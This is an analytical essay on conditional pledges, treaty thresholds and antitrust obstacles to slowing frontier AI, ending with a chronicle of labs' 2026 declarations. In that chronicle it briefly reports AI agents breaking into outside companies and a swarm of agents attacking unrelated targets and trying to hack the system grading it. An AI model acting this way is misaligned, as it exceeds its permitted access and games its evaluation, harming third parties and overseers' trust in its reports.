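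In *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (Marginal Revolution, August 2026), Tabarrok reported that refund bonuses had worked in laboratory experiments with Tim Cason and Robertas Zubrickas. But the organiser of an experiment can collect the contributions, while nobody can yet make an AI lab carry out a slowdown it has pledged. Without enforcement, a lab could sign, take the bonus if the pledge failed, and keep racing if it succeeded.

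### A march and a walkout

The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. The book's website has a page, *March to Stop Superintelligence*, where people can pledge to march in Washington for an international treaty banning superintelligence. The organisers will schedule the march only if 100,000 people pledge, because they think a small march could send the wrong message. They aim to give at least a month's notice.

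By 31 May 2026, 1,056 people had pledged, about 1 percent of the target, while 1,896 had signed up for news, which required no promise. Even a promise that will probably never take effect seems to put some people off, perhaps because they can't know whether they will be free on an unknown date. The low numbers suggest that removing the fear of marching alone is not enough to fill a quota, though they don't show that few people would march, since many may never have heard of the pledge. Even if the organisers reached 100,000, nothing would oblige the signers to turn up.

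A pledge for AI researchers would require much more of its signers. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, would have each signer stop work on advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees at each frontier lab signed. The proposal does not specify K or N. Its provisional list of labs is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Signers could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research.

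The organisers would keep names secret until the pledge took effect but publish the number of signers at each lab, without naming the labs. This could help with the preference falsification that Kuran describes, since researchers could learn how many colleagues shared their worries before revealing their own. By contrast, *Pacing the Frontier* asked its signatories for a public statement and did not commit them to stopping work.

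If the pledge requires N signatures at every lab, the staff of any one lab can block it. If each of the seven labs had an independent 80 percent chance of reaching N, the pledge would have a 21 percent chance of taking effect. Leaving out the Chinese labs would improve the odds, but some Western researchers might then refuse to sign.

The proposal begins with a survey to find out which version, if any, researchers would accept. That survey was still only an idea, with no results, and it would probably need a university or similar partner to provide ethical review. The other obstacles are serious:

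- The organisers would have to confirm where each signer worked without alerting the employer, and the proposal offers no risk-free way to do this.
- Signers could lose their income or their jobs. Those in the US on H-1B work visas would have 60 days to find a new sponsor.
- Researchers in China might face government scrutiny as well.

The pledge may also become less effective over time. One reader suggested that progress might depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. The proposal's author replied that labs still needed their researchers, but agreed that the time when a walkout could have a major effect might be ending. As AI does more of the research, a lab could lose many of its staff and still advance.

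### When the trigger is a dangerous model

A pledge can also depend on evidence of danger. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme in five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models too.
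4. The developer, with outside help if needed, investigates the model and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the models meet a safety standard.

This avoids an argument over whether AI in general is too dangerous, because labs can agree on a test before anyone knows who will fail it. But Alaga and Schuett leave open what counts as failing and which models are similar enough to be covered. They also warn that a leading lab might trigger a pause dishonestly to hold back its rivals, and that a lab that is behind might want one to catch up.

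*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) assesses how four versions of a pledge that binds only with enough signatures would fare under US antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

| Version | What commits the labs | Who checks | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Nobody formally | Low |
| Pausing agreement | A contract between labs, with penalties | The other labs | High |
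| Mutual auditor | Each lab's contract with the same auditor | The auditor | In between |
| Legal requirement | A law | A regulator | Largely removed |

Alaga and Schuett thought the mutual auditor was especially promising in the near term and wanted a legal requirement eventually. They note that a lab under a private contract might pay the penalty and continue development.

The table shows a conflict between making a pause effective and limiting its antitrust risk. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade, and courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to limit output without considering the reasons for them. As Felstead points out, a pause works better with firm commitments, verification and consequences for cheating, but these features would also help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement. Safety may not be an accepted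 defence, since in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* the Supreme Court rejected engineers' claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

### Where the antitrust problem stands

In an essay that Felstead quotes, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause "if other developers at or near the frontier also did so", provided this could be verified. This is looser than an assurance contract because it sets no number of developers and depends on their actions rather than their promises. If every lab made the same offer and took it literally, each would wait for the others to stop, and none would. A pledge that took effect once enough labs had signed would avoid this deadlock, but it would look even more like an agreement between competitors.

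On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow down. The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The consumers treat Amodei's September essay as an offer and the other companies' responses as acceptance. They also cite his remark that some safety discussions would need an antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. They argue that a slowdown would make their paid subscriptions less valuable, CBS News reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They may well lose, since companies can make similar statements without agreeing to anything. Still, the threat of triple damages gives any lab's lawyers a reason to advise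 against a clearer pledge.

Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks had proposed an exemption in July. Their *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies agree to delay or limit AI development if their only purpose was to reduce certain security risks, including loss of control and dangerous self-improvement. The companies would have to notify the Justice Department first and prove their purpose if sued. The government could still seek to stop an agreement likely to increase the risks overall. Congress had passed no such exemption when the consumers filed their suit.

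The politics of an antitrust exemption look unfavourable. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that sought both regulation and antitrust exemptions, as Law360 reported in *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes suspicion in the administration that the leading labs want to protect themselves from competition. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

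Most experts questioned in November for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an antitrust exemption, but many would welcome official guidance. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would currently challenge a plan. A favourable letter would help, but it would not prevent lawsuits by consumers or state governments. A law requiring all labs to slow down would protect them far better, and governments slowing AI by treaty would not need the labs to agree among themselves.

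### Conditional pledges in reverse

Some labs' safety policies contain conditions that have the opposite effect. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

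The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar provision. In the February 2026 version, Anthropic promised to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. When several labs are nearly level, a condition like this may not bind any of them, even if they all consider the risk significant.

An assurance contract binds its signers once enough others have joined, whereas a clause like OpenAI's releases a lab once a single rival has behaved badly. If six labs all had such a clause, and each was 95 percent likely to keep its safeguards for reasons of its own, there would be a 26 percent chance that at least one would drop them and so allow the others to relax theirs. The rival need not have promised anything, so a lab in another country could release all six.

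These clauses are defensible. A lab that keeps expensive safeguards while a rival does without them may lose customers without making the world much safer. The threat to respond could also discourage a rival from cutting corners, as the threat to restart does in Gan's model of a pause. But the threat deters only rivals that the response would hurt, and a lab under commercial pressure has an incentive to judge its rivals' safeguards harshly.

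OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than its rival limits how far it can lower its safeguards. If every lab followed that rule, the least careful one would still determine how far the others could lower theirs, but they would have to stay above its level, which they could otherwise match.

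## How have participation thresholds worked in treaties?

Most treaties with many members are conditional pledges. Their participation threshold is usually the number of states that must ratify, or formally agree to be bound, before the treaty takes effect. But no world government can make a state ratify, and a state that stays out may still benefit from much of what the members achieve.

### Why large treaties tend to be weak

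The economist Scott Barrett (1994) found in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* that treaties no outsider can enforce do little when many countries share the resource to be protected. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) uses a simpler model to explain this result.

In a model of a slowdown, each state that slows loses c and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of d. Because c is larger than d, no state slows on its own, although all would be better off if all did. The members of a treaty decide together whether to slow, while outsiders always race. If all k members slow, each gains dk − c, so the treaty is worth carrying out only if k is greater than c/d. The stable number of members is the smallest whole number above c/d.

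At that size, every member is essential. If one leaves, the rest no longer gain by slowing, so they stop slowing and the member that left loses its share of the benefit. In a larger treaty, a member can leave and expect the others to keep slowing.

The table applies this to five states and a cost of 4. The first column is Barrett's example, and the other two use smaller benefits.

| Benefit to each state from every state that slows | 3 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
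|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the stable treaty | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Each member's gain | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Each outsider's gain | 6 | 4.5 | No outsiders |
| Each state's gain if all five slowed | 11 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

All five states join only when they have hardly anything to gain. In Barrett's most extreme example, 150 countries can sustain full cooperation, but each gives up 149 for a benefit of 150.

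A treaty can also attract many members by requiring little of them. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* compares agreements to stop the spread of plant pests. Under one regional agreement, a committee decides by majority vote which import controls members should do their best to apply. The worldwide convention, which had 81 signatories, is weaker.

Barrett rejects harsher threats, such as an agreement among the five states to race forever if any of them ever left, because the states could always meet again and would all prefer to renegotiate. In the first column, if one of the five members leaves, the other four still gain 8 each by continuing, so they won't stop in order to punish it, and the leaver gets 12 instead of 11. The threat to restart in Gan's model of a pause failed for a similar reason when racing was very dangerous.

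Barrett also argues that a treaty that can stop members from leaving can also stop them from cheating, since a cheat can do no more harm than a state that leaves. This assumes that every state can see what the others do. No state has left the Biological Weapons Convention, but Finke notes that Boris Yeltsin, as president of Russia, admitted that his country had violated it. A state that cheats in secret benefits from the others' restraint until they find out, so an AI treaty would need more protection against cheating than Barrett's model suggests.

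### Making it costly to stay out

Suppose the five states agree that the treaty will take effect only if all of them ratify it. No state can then free-ride if the others keep to that condition. But they may not, because if one state refuses, the other four can gain 8 each by dropping the condition and going ahead. A state that foresees this has a reason to refuse.

Most treaties end up with more members than they need to take effect. Barrett infers that a minimum-participation clause usually helps states that already want to join do so together, but does little to stop free-riding. To stop free-riding, a treaty has to make staying out less attractive.

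Trade restrictions are one way to do this. Suppose each member restricts its trade with outsiders, lowering each outsider's payoff by 0.4. The table shows how much a state in the first example gains by joining, if the other members keep slowing down whether or not it joins.

| Other states that have joined | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without trade restrictions | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
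| With trade restrictions | −1 | −0.6 | −0.2 | +0.2 | +0.6 |

The restrictions turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, in which each state wants to join once three others have. Since no state wants to go first, a clause that brings the treaty into effect only at four members makes it safe to sign. The clause would not be enough without the restrictions, because no state would then want to join at all. The example ignores the harm to members, who also lose trade under the restrictions and may hesitate to impose them while most of the world is still outside the treaty.

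### Four rules for taking effect

Four well-known treaties set their participation thresholds in different ways.

| Treaty | What it needed to take effect | When it took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1987), on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | 11 ratifications, covering two-thirds of world consumption | January 1989 |
| Kyoto Protocol (1997), on greenhouse gases | 55 parties, including industrial countries with 55% of that group's emissions | February 2005 |
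| Paris Agreement (2015), on greenhouse gases | 55 parties with 55% of world emissions | November 2016 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | All of 44 named states | Not in force |

The Montreal Protocol combined its threshold with trade restrictions. Within a year of its taking effect, members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members. Finke counts 197 ratifications and no withdrawals. Before the Kyoto talks, some delegates hoped to repeat this success with climate change, but Barrett thought the comparison too hopeful. The benefits of protecting the ozone layer so far outweighed the costs that every industrial country would have wanted to ban the chemicals even if no other did. The treaty mainly had to bring in poorer countries and keep production from moving to non-members. Montreal therefore shows that trade restrictions can complete a coalition whose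 core members were already willing, which is easier than creating one among states that would each rather race.

Kyoto had a similar threshold but no penalty for staying out. The United States, with about 36 percent of the industrial countries' 1990 emissions, rejected the protocol in 2001. Russia had about 17 percent and the rest had only 47 percent together, so Kyoto could not take effect without Russia. Russia ratified it in late 2004, a few months after the European Union agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. President Putin had said the EU's flexibility in those talks would help ratification. A threshold based on shares can give a fairly small party great bargaining power once a larger one has refused. Canada announced in 2011 that it was leaving and faced no penalty.

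The Paris Agreement used the same two numbers but counted the whole world's emissions. Countries other than China and the United States produced about 62 percent of those emissions, so no single state could block the agreement, and it took effect in less than a year. It also required less, because each country sets its own target. The United States has since left, rejoined, and given notice that it will leave again. According to Finke, only 57 of the 194 parties had submitted their latest national plans by September 2025, seven months after they were due.

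The test-ban treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it. These are the states that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear reactors, and each has a veto. India, which objected to this rule from the start, never signed, and neither did Pakistan or North Korea. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed but did not ratify. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, which left nine of the 44 ratifications missing. The treaty has still done some good. In the 25 years after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, North Korea was the only state known to have done so, and a worldwide network built to detect tests is already running. But on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty takes effect.

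A threshold based on computing power would be awkward for an AI treaty because it could make China's membership either unnecessary or essential. If the United States has 90 percent of the American and Chinese total, as Parrack's estimate implies, any threshold from 55 to 90 percent would let the treaty take effect without China. A higher threshold would give China as firm a veto as if the treaty had named it.

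### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In all these examples, the benefit grows steadily as more states take part. The benefit may instead depend on staying below a level at which catastrophe strikes. Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg have tested how people behave when they know this level and when they don't. In their first study, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), fear of crossing a known level turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, and groups almost always cooperated. Cooperation collapsed when groups were unsure where the level was, but uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be made no difference.

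Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then looked for the amount of uncertainty at which cooperation fails. They had 500 students in Magdeburg play in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten cheap poker chips (€0.10 each) and ten expensive ones (€1 each). Every contributed chip paid each group member €0.05. If the group's total fell short of a target, every member lost €15. The target was 150 chips in one version. In the others, it was equally likely to be anywhere within a stated range, and a computerised wheel picked it after everyone had contributed.

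Theory predicts a sharp dividing line. A player who contributes one more expensive chip loses €0.95 overall. If the target lies within a range of R chips, that chip lowers the risk of losing €15 by 1/R, so it is worth contributing when:

15/R ≥ 0.95, or R ≤ 15.8

The last chip is worth €1.50 to the player as insurance when the range is 10, but only €0.75 when the range is 20. So with the wider range, each player does better by holding back, although the group still does best by reaching the top of the range.

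| Target, in chips | Groups that avoided the loss | Players who contributed at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 for certain, and the rest had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None for certain, and one group had a 7% chance | 18% |

Before contributing, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount. The pledges were not binding, and players mostly kept them only when it was in their interest. Players who faced a wide range told the researchers that they had chosen their proposals and pledges mainly to get others to contribute more.

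AI looks more like the uncertain case. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the US non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. MIRI acknowledges that nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous system, and as a precaution it set the limit slightly below what developers used for some leading models in 2025. Experts also disagree about whether a catastrophe is likely at all, a question the students never had to consider.

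Better tests of AI systems might not help much until they were very good. In the experiment, narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 did not save any group. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups still cooperate more with an uncertain trigger point than with none.

The size of the catastrophe also matters more than the experiments might suggest. The dividing line is the loss divided by the net cost of a chip, so players who stood to lose €95 instead of €15 should have cooperated even with a range of 100. A government that believed AI could kill everyone might accept a burdensome limit even if it was very unsure where the danger begins, but one that expected a milder disaster, or a large reward for racing, would not.

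A treaty can also set a limit of its own, such as 10²⁴ operations. Everyone would know exactly where that limit lay, but crossing it would not in itself cause a disaster, so the other parties would have to impose the consequences. Barrett and Dannenberg draw this lesson for climate change, suggesting that states need penalties like the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions when the natural danger is too vague to deter anyone.

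### Whom the AI drafts need

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is an earlier draft treaty with the same limit of 10²⁴ operations. It would take effect 60 days after any two states ratified it. No holdout could block it, and its yearly conferences could begin while membership was still small. But two states with no advanced AI could bring it into force without slowing anything. The first leading AI power to ratify would have to stop its own labs with no assurance that any rival would follow. The draft also has no trade restrictions, so in Barrett's terms a state could do better by staying out.

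Under MIRI's draft treaty, the United States and China would be the first members of a governing council that decides by consensus, so either could veto a decision. The draft doesn't say how many ratifications are needed for it to take effect, but the treaty would hardly work without both countries. MIRI's researchers estimate that an American pause alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement might last a couple of years before somebody else did.

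In Barrett's theory, cooperation is easier to sustain between two countries than among many. If two states would both gain by slowing together, a treaty between them can always sustain itself, because neither can leave and expect the other to continue. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* similarly argues that a large emitter has a reason to cut emissions if disaster is unavoidable without its cuts and it trusts enough of the other large emitters to act. This favours starting with the United States and China, provided that each can see what the other is doing and neither could win the race permanently before the other responded.

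To encourage everyone else to join, MIRI's draft uses access to chips much as the Montreal Protocol used trade. Members could buy AI chips and run them under supervision. They would normally refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to outsiders, and could also cut off outsiders' access to chips in members' data centres. Outsiders would lose more if members controlled more of the chip supply chain. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, probably could not join as a state because of its disputed status. It could instead declare itself bound by the treaty and accept inspections, as it already does under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

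This threat would be strong against a country that has to import its chips. It would be much weaker against China, which has begun to make its own, and weaker still against the United States, whose companies design most of the world's AI chips. So the restrictions could help complete a coalition led by these two countries but could do little to bring either of them in, which again resembles what happened at Montreal.

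If any state, member or not, still tried to build superintelligence, the draft would allow members to sabotage its computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. MIRI's researchers think leaders who understood the danger would be willing to use force. By Barrett's test, the threat works only if members would prefer to carry it out, which is doubtful when the target has nuclear weapons. Sanctions may not be enough either. North Korea continued to build nuclear weapons after leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, despite years of sanctions.

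### The right to leave

States may be more willing to join a treaty they can leave. Finke thinks this matters especially for AI, because a government's view of the risks and benefits could change quickly. A state that felt trapped might also be more likely to break the rules.

The drafts differ widely on how hard leaving should be:

| | Length of the treaty | Notice a state must give | What a state must do before leaving |
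|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | No end date | 6 months | Explain the extraordinary events behind its decision |
| MIRI's draft | No end date | 12 months | Give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment |
| Finke's proposal | 5 years, with a possible 2-year extension | 4 months | Cite extraordinary events |

Finke chose four months because that is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. If a country outside the treaty suddenly obtained enough chips to match the members, the members could leave in time to stay ahead of it. If no outsider could do this, he would leave out the withdrawal clause. Under the general law of treaties, a state usually has no right to leave a treaty that doesn't mention withdrawal unless all the other parties agree.

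An easy exit makes joining less risky, as the option to restart did in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Leaving with notice is much less dangerous to the others than cheating, since they can all prepare to resume at the same time. But Finke acknowledges that if a treaty has a fixed end date, developers who expect it to lapse can spend its last years preparing to expand as fast as possible.

MIRI's draft makes joining almost irreversible. A state that left would have no large chip clusters, no way to make more, and no protection from attack if it tried to rebuild them. This would reassure the other members that no partner was using the treaty to build up its chip industry before leaving. But a state would also have to be sure about the danger before signing, and few governments are.

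States have seldom used their right to leave the treaties that Finke surveyed. The main exceptions are North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which many members do not recognise, and American withdrawals from the Paris Agreement and from a 1972 treaty with the Soviet Union limiting missile defences. This record suggests that a withdrawal clause need not lead many members to leave. The evidence is weaker for AI, because many of those treaties asked members to give up things they did not badly want, and the states most tempted to leave often never joined. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and no state with nuclear weapons has signed the newer treaty that would ban them.

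## Did the labs' declarations of 2026 set off a cascade?

On 12 September 2026, leaders of four rival AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another. This looks like Granovetter's riot, in which one person's entry is enough to bring in the next. But a lab can easily endorse a slowdown without meaning to slow down. A lab gives up much more by delaying a training run, cancelling a release or letting outsiders watch its work, so these acts are better evidence of whether the labs were following one another.

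### From January to September

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if every other company and country paused too. Amodei thought that he and Hassabis could agree on a slower pace, and that the real obstacle was competition with China.

On 4 June, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, which used internal data to show how much AI development the company was handing over to AI. Marina Favaro, the head of internal research, and Jack Clark, the head of policy, wrote it (SiliconANGLE, 2026). They wanted the world to have the option of slowing or briefly pausing frontier AI, Verdict reported. But Anthropic favoured a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped on the same terms (Fortune, 2026), so a pause by American labs alone would not have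 met its condition, even if all of them had joined.

Labs also had no way to confirm that a rival had stopped, and no agreed measure of how fast was too fast (The Next Web, *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*). Anthropic planned to discuss these problems with other labs and policymakers. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think Anthropic's call was genuine and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*).

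The day before, OpenAI had written that no single lab should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments had to set the rules, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. So Anthropic was waiting for its rivals, and OpenAI, the main one, was waiting for governments.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei later described how a swarm of agents had attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the system grading it. The damage was minimal, but he thought a more capable swarm with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe.

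The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* appeared the same month. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. It committed no lab to anything, but its 1,171 signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Schulman praised the statement for creating common knowledge, and also wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government.

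Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 12 September. Berkowitz records that Musk endorsed it an hour later and Altman at 12:30. Hassabis was more guarded at 7 p.m., saying the direction was right but the details needed work. All three were responding to Amodei, and Altman repeated Amodei's phrase "pace the frontier", which came from the July statement.

But Altman made his most costly announcement of that weekend the day before the essay appeared, so it was not a response to it. He told Fortune that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

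### What Amodei offered

The essay set out three steps, which labs and governments need not take strictly in order.

| Step | What would happen | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators get ongoing, employee-like access to each lab | Nobody else, since Anthropic committed to this at once |
| Democratic coordination | Labs in democracies set common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress | The other labs and, for some measures, their governments |
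| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones | Governments on both sides |

Only the first step was unilateral, and it doesn't slow anything down. Amodei cites the precedent of banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Evaluators could check whether a lab was keeping a later promise to slow down. They could also report incidents that the lab might prefer to keep quiet, so the commitment carries some risk for the lab.

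In the second step, Amodei wrote, democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead authoritarian countries, chiefly China, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. He also wrote that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. These two claims are hard to reconcile. By the AI Futures Project's estimate, if the leading companies stood still, a rival could draw level with them in roughly twelve months. If that is right, democracies acting alone could gain a year at most, unless their lead grew.

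Amodei wanted the US lead over China to grow. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that his essay asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. These measures would make the second step easier and the third harder. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States was also restricting China's access to computing power (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026).

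The limit may be looser than Amodei suggests. *America First*, a Substack article, speculates that a slowdown among US labs would also slow developers of open models elsewhere, who depend partly on American progress. US labs could then slow down together and keep their lead. The article admits that the evidence for this is thin.

Late on 12 September, David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that this was either an election stunt or "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour the companies they regulate.

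### What the labs and governments did next

The US government, the largest single party, showed no interest in joining. The day after the essay appeared, Trump played down the calls for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Two days later, House Speaker Johnson said that AI companies could regulate themselves. Qi reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought labs should answer for what they create but that staying ahead of China was important. In Corsetti and colleagues' model, a large party that visibly stays out makes everyone else less willing to join.

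The table shows the main measures that followed.

| 2026 | Measure | Who took part | Does it slow AI development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | It held back one release |
| 29 September | White House accord | Six US companies | No |
| 9 November | Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | No |
| 30 November | Delayed training and a waiting period | Anthropic | Yes, by a few weeks |

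OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). This was a real sacrifice for a company competing for customers. But the stated reason was the model's failings, and OpenAI might have done the same even if no rival had said anything about pacing.

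*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the White House accord calls for companies to set up. A company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks both, and a board committee oversees everything. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. None of this limits how fast they develop AI, and the accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

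*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes Amodei telling reporters that the accord was only "a start". Sacks welcomed it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, although it did not include the slowdown he had dared them to make. On the same day, OpenAI launched products designed to make AI more capable and independent.

The White House also took steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised in his second essay. If both governments used it honestly, an accident in one country could quickly become common knowledge between them. But neither government would learn from it how fast the other's labs were advancing, which each would need to know during a slowdown.

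Signatories to the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, France and Canada signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. Google and Meta had signed the White House accord six weeks earlier, so signing one declaration did not reliably lead to signing the next.

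Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on the day it signed the Paris Call. The model scored 174 on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The previous record was 169, and the record had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the gain equalled roughly four months' progress. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it later that month. These releases show the two labs were still competing hard. They are weak evidence about whether the September declarations slowed research, because the labs had probably done much of the work on both models before then.

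### Anthropic's voluntary measures

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei proposed that US legislation cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing. He also announced that Anthropic had already started to slow down in two ways.

The first was Anthropic's postponement of pretraining, the longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the nearest rival were three months behind, six weeks would be half the lead.

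The second was a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model in research on improving later ones. Amodei himself recommended 60 to 90 days (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026), but said Anthropic might lengthen its wait over time.

A 14-day wait might do little to slow a lab. If a lab finished a new frontier model every 13 weeks and stopped all research during the wait, a 14-day wait would make each cycle about 15 percent longer, while a 90-day wait would roughly double it. The real effect would be smaller in both cases, because researchers could keep using older models.

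Anthropic also gave up little by delaying. It moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which it had reason to do anyway. Investors did not seem alarmed either. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, although other news may have moved them. Because Anthropic gave up little, the delay is easier for other labs to copy but is also a weaker signal.

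Still, the two measures partly meet Sacks's dare. Anthropic took both without a law or a promise from any rival. It had also held back one model from full internal use, paused the general release of new frontier models and begun working with embedded evaluators. METR agreed in October to assess the company, and in November it published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, so progress had already sped up by the time Anthropic began to slow it.

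### China's answers

The Chinese government answered on 14 September. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only hamper the global governance of AI. He called for its "open and inclusive development", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). He did not say whether China would slow down if American labs did.

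An editorial in Global Times had already called the essay a "Cold War playbook", a charge that was easy to make because the essay demanded chip controls. Anthropic had argued earlier in 2026 that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for China to catch up. A Chinese reader could reasonably conclude that the company wanted a slowdown only on terms that kept the United States ahead.

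Chinese officials don't dismiss the danger altogether. The head of the Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks, ABC News reported. But managing risks is compatible with developing AI as fast as possible. Gao Wen, who sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount". He wanted rules that make AI trustworthy without holding it back (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*).

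Xu Zhijun, Huawei's rotating chairman, left more room for a change of mind. *美国巨头们呼吁放缓AI开发* (2026), a Chinese technology news report from 快科技, quoted him as saying that people in China probably feel the risks of AI much less than people in the US industry do, and that Chinese developers should catch up first. Once they reached a high enough level, he said, they would see the dangers for themselves and judge them as American labs do.

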